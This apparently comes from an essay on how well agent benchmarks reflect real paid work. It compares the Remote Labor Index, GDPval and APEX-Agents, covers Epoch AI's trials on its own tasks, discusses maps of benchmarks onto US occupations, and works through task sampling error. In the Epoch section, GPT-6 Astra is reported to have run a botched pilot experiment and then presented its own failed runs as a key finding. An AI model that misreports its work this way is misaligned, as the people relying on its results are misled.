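GDPval's professionals wrote their requests specifically for the benchmark. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, instead uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief (adapted for the benchmark), the files that came with it and the freelancer's work. Human evaluators decide whether a client would find the agent's version at least as good as the freelancer's.

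According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each. Payment is better evidence of demand than an expert's opinion that somebody might want the work.

Brand and Burnham compared these two benchmarks with APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

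| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task source | Experts, based on their own work | Experts, who made the tasks hard for models | Completed freelance projects |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Files supplied | Only those needed | Many irrelevant ones too | Only those needed |
| Grading | Experts compare the work with a person's | A model applies a rubric | Experts compare the work with a person's |
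| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

All three benchmarks are meant to measure valuable work, but the best scores ranged from 4% to 74%. Task length can't be the only reason for the gap, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks and its best score is in the middle. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of 3D models, animation, video and audio, which are harder for agents than documents. One project, a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations, took the freelancer 60 hours.

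That mix doesn't reflect freelance work as a whole. The index includes only projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening in a web viewer, so it excludes many kinds of writing and analysis. Freelancers also had to agree to hand over old projects for an average of $41 each, which may have ruled out more sensitive or valuable ones.

Scores on the index have risen quickly. At first, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to the required standard. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, which match 38, 20 and 15 projects out of 240. (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) The newer models also had better harnesses. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the software they needed, so some of the increase probably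 comes from removing those limits.

### One organisation's own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on work its own staff do. Its earlier trial, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, used three tasks, most of them from one researcher's job. In October 2026, Epoch expanded this to 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, experiment planning and data centre research. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee, and had one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

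Epoch grades the work against the criteria it would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% means Epoch would be willing to automate the task. The two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the criteria it meets may be the easy ones.

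For example, GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A report like that could meet most criteria for structure and presentation even though its main conclusion was wrong.

The November round tested six models, including two newer ones from the same companies. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

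High scores on many benchmarks therefore don't guarantee that a model can do Epoch's work. One likely reason is that benchmarks don't measure some qualities that matter at work, such as the judgement to notice that an experiment has failed.

A test this small can't separate models with similar scores, though. Suppose that on 11 tasks, the number in October, the difference between two models' scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. The margin of error on the average difference would be about 13 points, so a 10-point lead would be weak evidence that one model was better.

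Epoch also drops tasks that models can do. In October it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Tasks that a model could do reliably might therefore no longer be in the test. The finding that no model met the standard shows that models still can't do some of Epoch's work to that standard, but it doesn't show how much.

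Fable 5.1 could make a basic chart, but when Epoch asked for a graphic in its house style and supplied many examples, the model put too much information in it. An Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart from the same request.

Whether work is good enough also depends on who it is for. A company with a different house style, or less demanding readers, might accept more of it. Epoch's tasks are strong evidence about work at Epoch, because the people who set the standard are the ones who need the work. They are reasonable evidence about similar research organisations, but weak evidence about a wedding planner or a school.

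### Mapping benchmarks to jobs

Epoch's tasks come from one employer. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of the whole US labour market are covered by agent benchmarks. They collected 43 benchmarks with a total of 72,342 tasks and sampled 10,288 of them, with at most 300 from most of the large benchmarks.

GPT-5 read each sampled task and matched it to entries in two classifications based on O\*NET. One groups occupations into 23 job families, such as legal work or sales. The other lists 41 work activities, such as getting information or coordinating with other people. A task can match several entries in each.

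The 43 benchmarks together covered 56.5% of the job classification and 85.4% of the activities. These figures make coverage look broader than it is. The published job percentages are all multiples of 1/23, so they evidently count job families, and 56.5% is 13 of 23. A family appears to count as covered even if only a few tasks belong to it.

GDPval and GAIA each covered 11 job families, the most of any single benchmark, although GAIA is a set of general questions for AI assistants and wasn't designed around occupations. GDPval covered more of the activities, 58.5% compared with 26.8% for GAIA.

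Benchmark tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, a job family with 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues point to three other families that do most of their work on computers but get little attention:

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital (%) | Share of benchmark examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88 | 1.4 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71 | 0.7 |
| Legal | 70 | 0.3 |

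The likely reason is convenience, since code can be graded by running tests and a management plan can't. Artefact benchmarks are meant to grade that second kind of work. None of the suites in the earlier sections, from DV-World to VisualArtifactSpec, is among the 43, so the concentration on computing applies to agent benchmarks in general and may be less severe for artefact benchmarks.

The paper gives two different accounts of its check on GPT-5's matching. The main text reports 90 examples and two annotators, with agreement of 90.9% for jobs and 89.3% for activities. An appendix reports 20 examples from each benchmark and three annotators, with agreement of 92% and 93%. The agreement figures are similar, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusions, but the size of the check is unclear. In the appendix's account, the annotators reviewed matches that GPT-5 had already made, so, as in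 the DualGraph study, they may have accepted answers they wouldn't have given themselves.

Another map, Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, gives a different impression of some fields. It counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more benchmark prompts. Across 29 benchmarks, 208 of 923 occupations are covered. Computing is again well covered, with 29 of 36 occupations, but so is legal work, with 5 of 7. Legal work can be neglected by one measure and well covered by the other because there are so few legal occupations that a small number of tasks is enough to cover most of them. Mercor makes benchmarks, including APEX-Agents, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the economy needs more of them.

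### What employment shares miss

A benchmark's tasks could be divided among occupations in exact proportion to employment and still not match the demand for charts, decks, reports and web sites. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 nurses who each make one slide deck a year, and 50 managers who each make two a week. The managers make about 5,000 decks a year, five times as many as the nurses, but a benchmark that followed employment would have 20 deck tasks for nurses for every one for managers.

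People in many occupations also need artefacts. If a sales manager wants a dashboard, GPT-5 might match the task to computing rather than sales because somebody has to write code for it. Wang and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity with a request to build a music recommendation system, which could belong to media or to computing. Some of the apparent concentration on computing may therefore come from tasks that people in other jobs want done.

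Employment figures leave out unpaid uses of AI, such as making a student's presentation, a club's web site or a family's holiday plan. People may also ask an agent for things they would never have paid anyone to make, so past spending is an imperfect guide to future demand.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing fields by their share of employment or GDP for a different reason. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven and that many tasks can't justify the price of the best models, so a benchmark should cover the fields where those models are most valuable. Their 206 tasks include chip design, biology and quantitative trading but leave out government and real estate. This selection suits someone who wants to know where an expensive model will pay for itself, but it's a poor way to find out whether agents can make what most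 people need. It also still depends on their own forecast of where the models will be most valuable.

### Five reasons to believe that people need a task

Benchmark designers justify their tasks in five main ways, and many combine several. Each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Justification | Examples | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody made the request | Remote Labor Index, WebDevJudge | A comparison of the requests that designers kept with those they discarded |
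| A professional has done similar work | GDPval, APEX-Agents | Records of what other people in the job produce |
| The occupation is large or well paid | GDPval | Counts of the artefacts that each occupation makes |
| Somebody published the finished work | OpenSkillEval | The brief that led to it |
| The authors think people need it | KNOWS, VisualArtifactSpec | Requests from the people the task describes |

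Real requests are the best starting point, but designers usually filter or rewrite them, as in WebDevJudge and DV-World. Publishing the length, subject and type of requests before and after each filter would show what had changed. How much the person paid also matters, because somebody who paid a freelancer $600 almost certainly wanted the result, while somebody who typed a sentence into a free service may only have been curious.

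**Professionals' accounts of their work** include details an outsider wouldn't think of, such as which standard a quote for medical equipment has to meet. But people who choose examples from memory are likely to pick complete, interesting projects over small tasks like spending half an hour correcting a colleague's spreadsheet. Later revisions can make the tasks even less like ordinary work. Language models helped make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham say it's unclear how much less representative this made the tasks.

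A good way to check whether benchmark tasks reflect real work would be to ask 50 analysts to record every chart, deck and report they make for two weeks, along with the request that led to each one. Researchers could work out what share of those requests resembled a benchmark task, and which common requests the benchmark missed.

Occupational statistics help designers avoid covering only the fields they know, but designers can't choose tasks from these statistics alone. An occupation's large share of national wages doesn't show whether its members spend their time on slides or on the phone. The same work diaries could fill this gap if they covered enough occupations.

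Published artefacts show that somebody thought the work was worth finishing but, as with OpenSkillEval's web sites, we would need the original brief to know what the client asked for.

**The authors' own judgement** is the weakest justification when they write tasks for people whose jobs they have never done, as KNOWS does for teachers and wedding planners. It is much stronger at Epoch, where the authors do the work themselves and would use an agent's version if it were good enough, though the results apply to fewer people.

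### Sampling from the work

Even when a benchmark's tasks come from a good source, its scores depend partly on which tasks were sampled. Few of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed accounted for this kind of uncertainty when comparing models.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have few enough tasks for this to matter. If each of GDPval's 220 public tasks counted as one independent result, a score of 74% would have a margin of error of about 6 points. GPT-5.2 Pro's 3-point lead over GPT-5.2 would then be weak evidence that Pro is better, although a task-by-task comparison might narrow the margin. Fable 5's score of 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index has a margin of nearly 5 points.

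These margins only account for chance in which tasks ended up in the set. They assume that the tasks are a random sample of some larger group, and GDPval's tasks could at most represent those that these professionals would have written if OpenAI had asked for more. If professionals tend to leave out tedious or badly defined work, adding another 10,000 of their tasks would shrink the margin without correcting the omission.

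The mix of tasks can also change a score by more than the margin suggests. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of slide decks and 40% of spreadsheets. It would score 60% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but would succeed only 44% of the time in an accounts department that needs nine spreadsheets for every deck. No single mix suits every employer, so benchmark designers should publish results for each type of task, which employers can then weight by their own needs.
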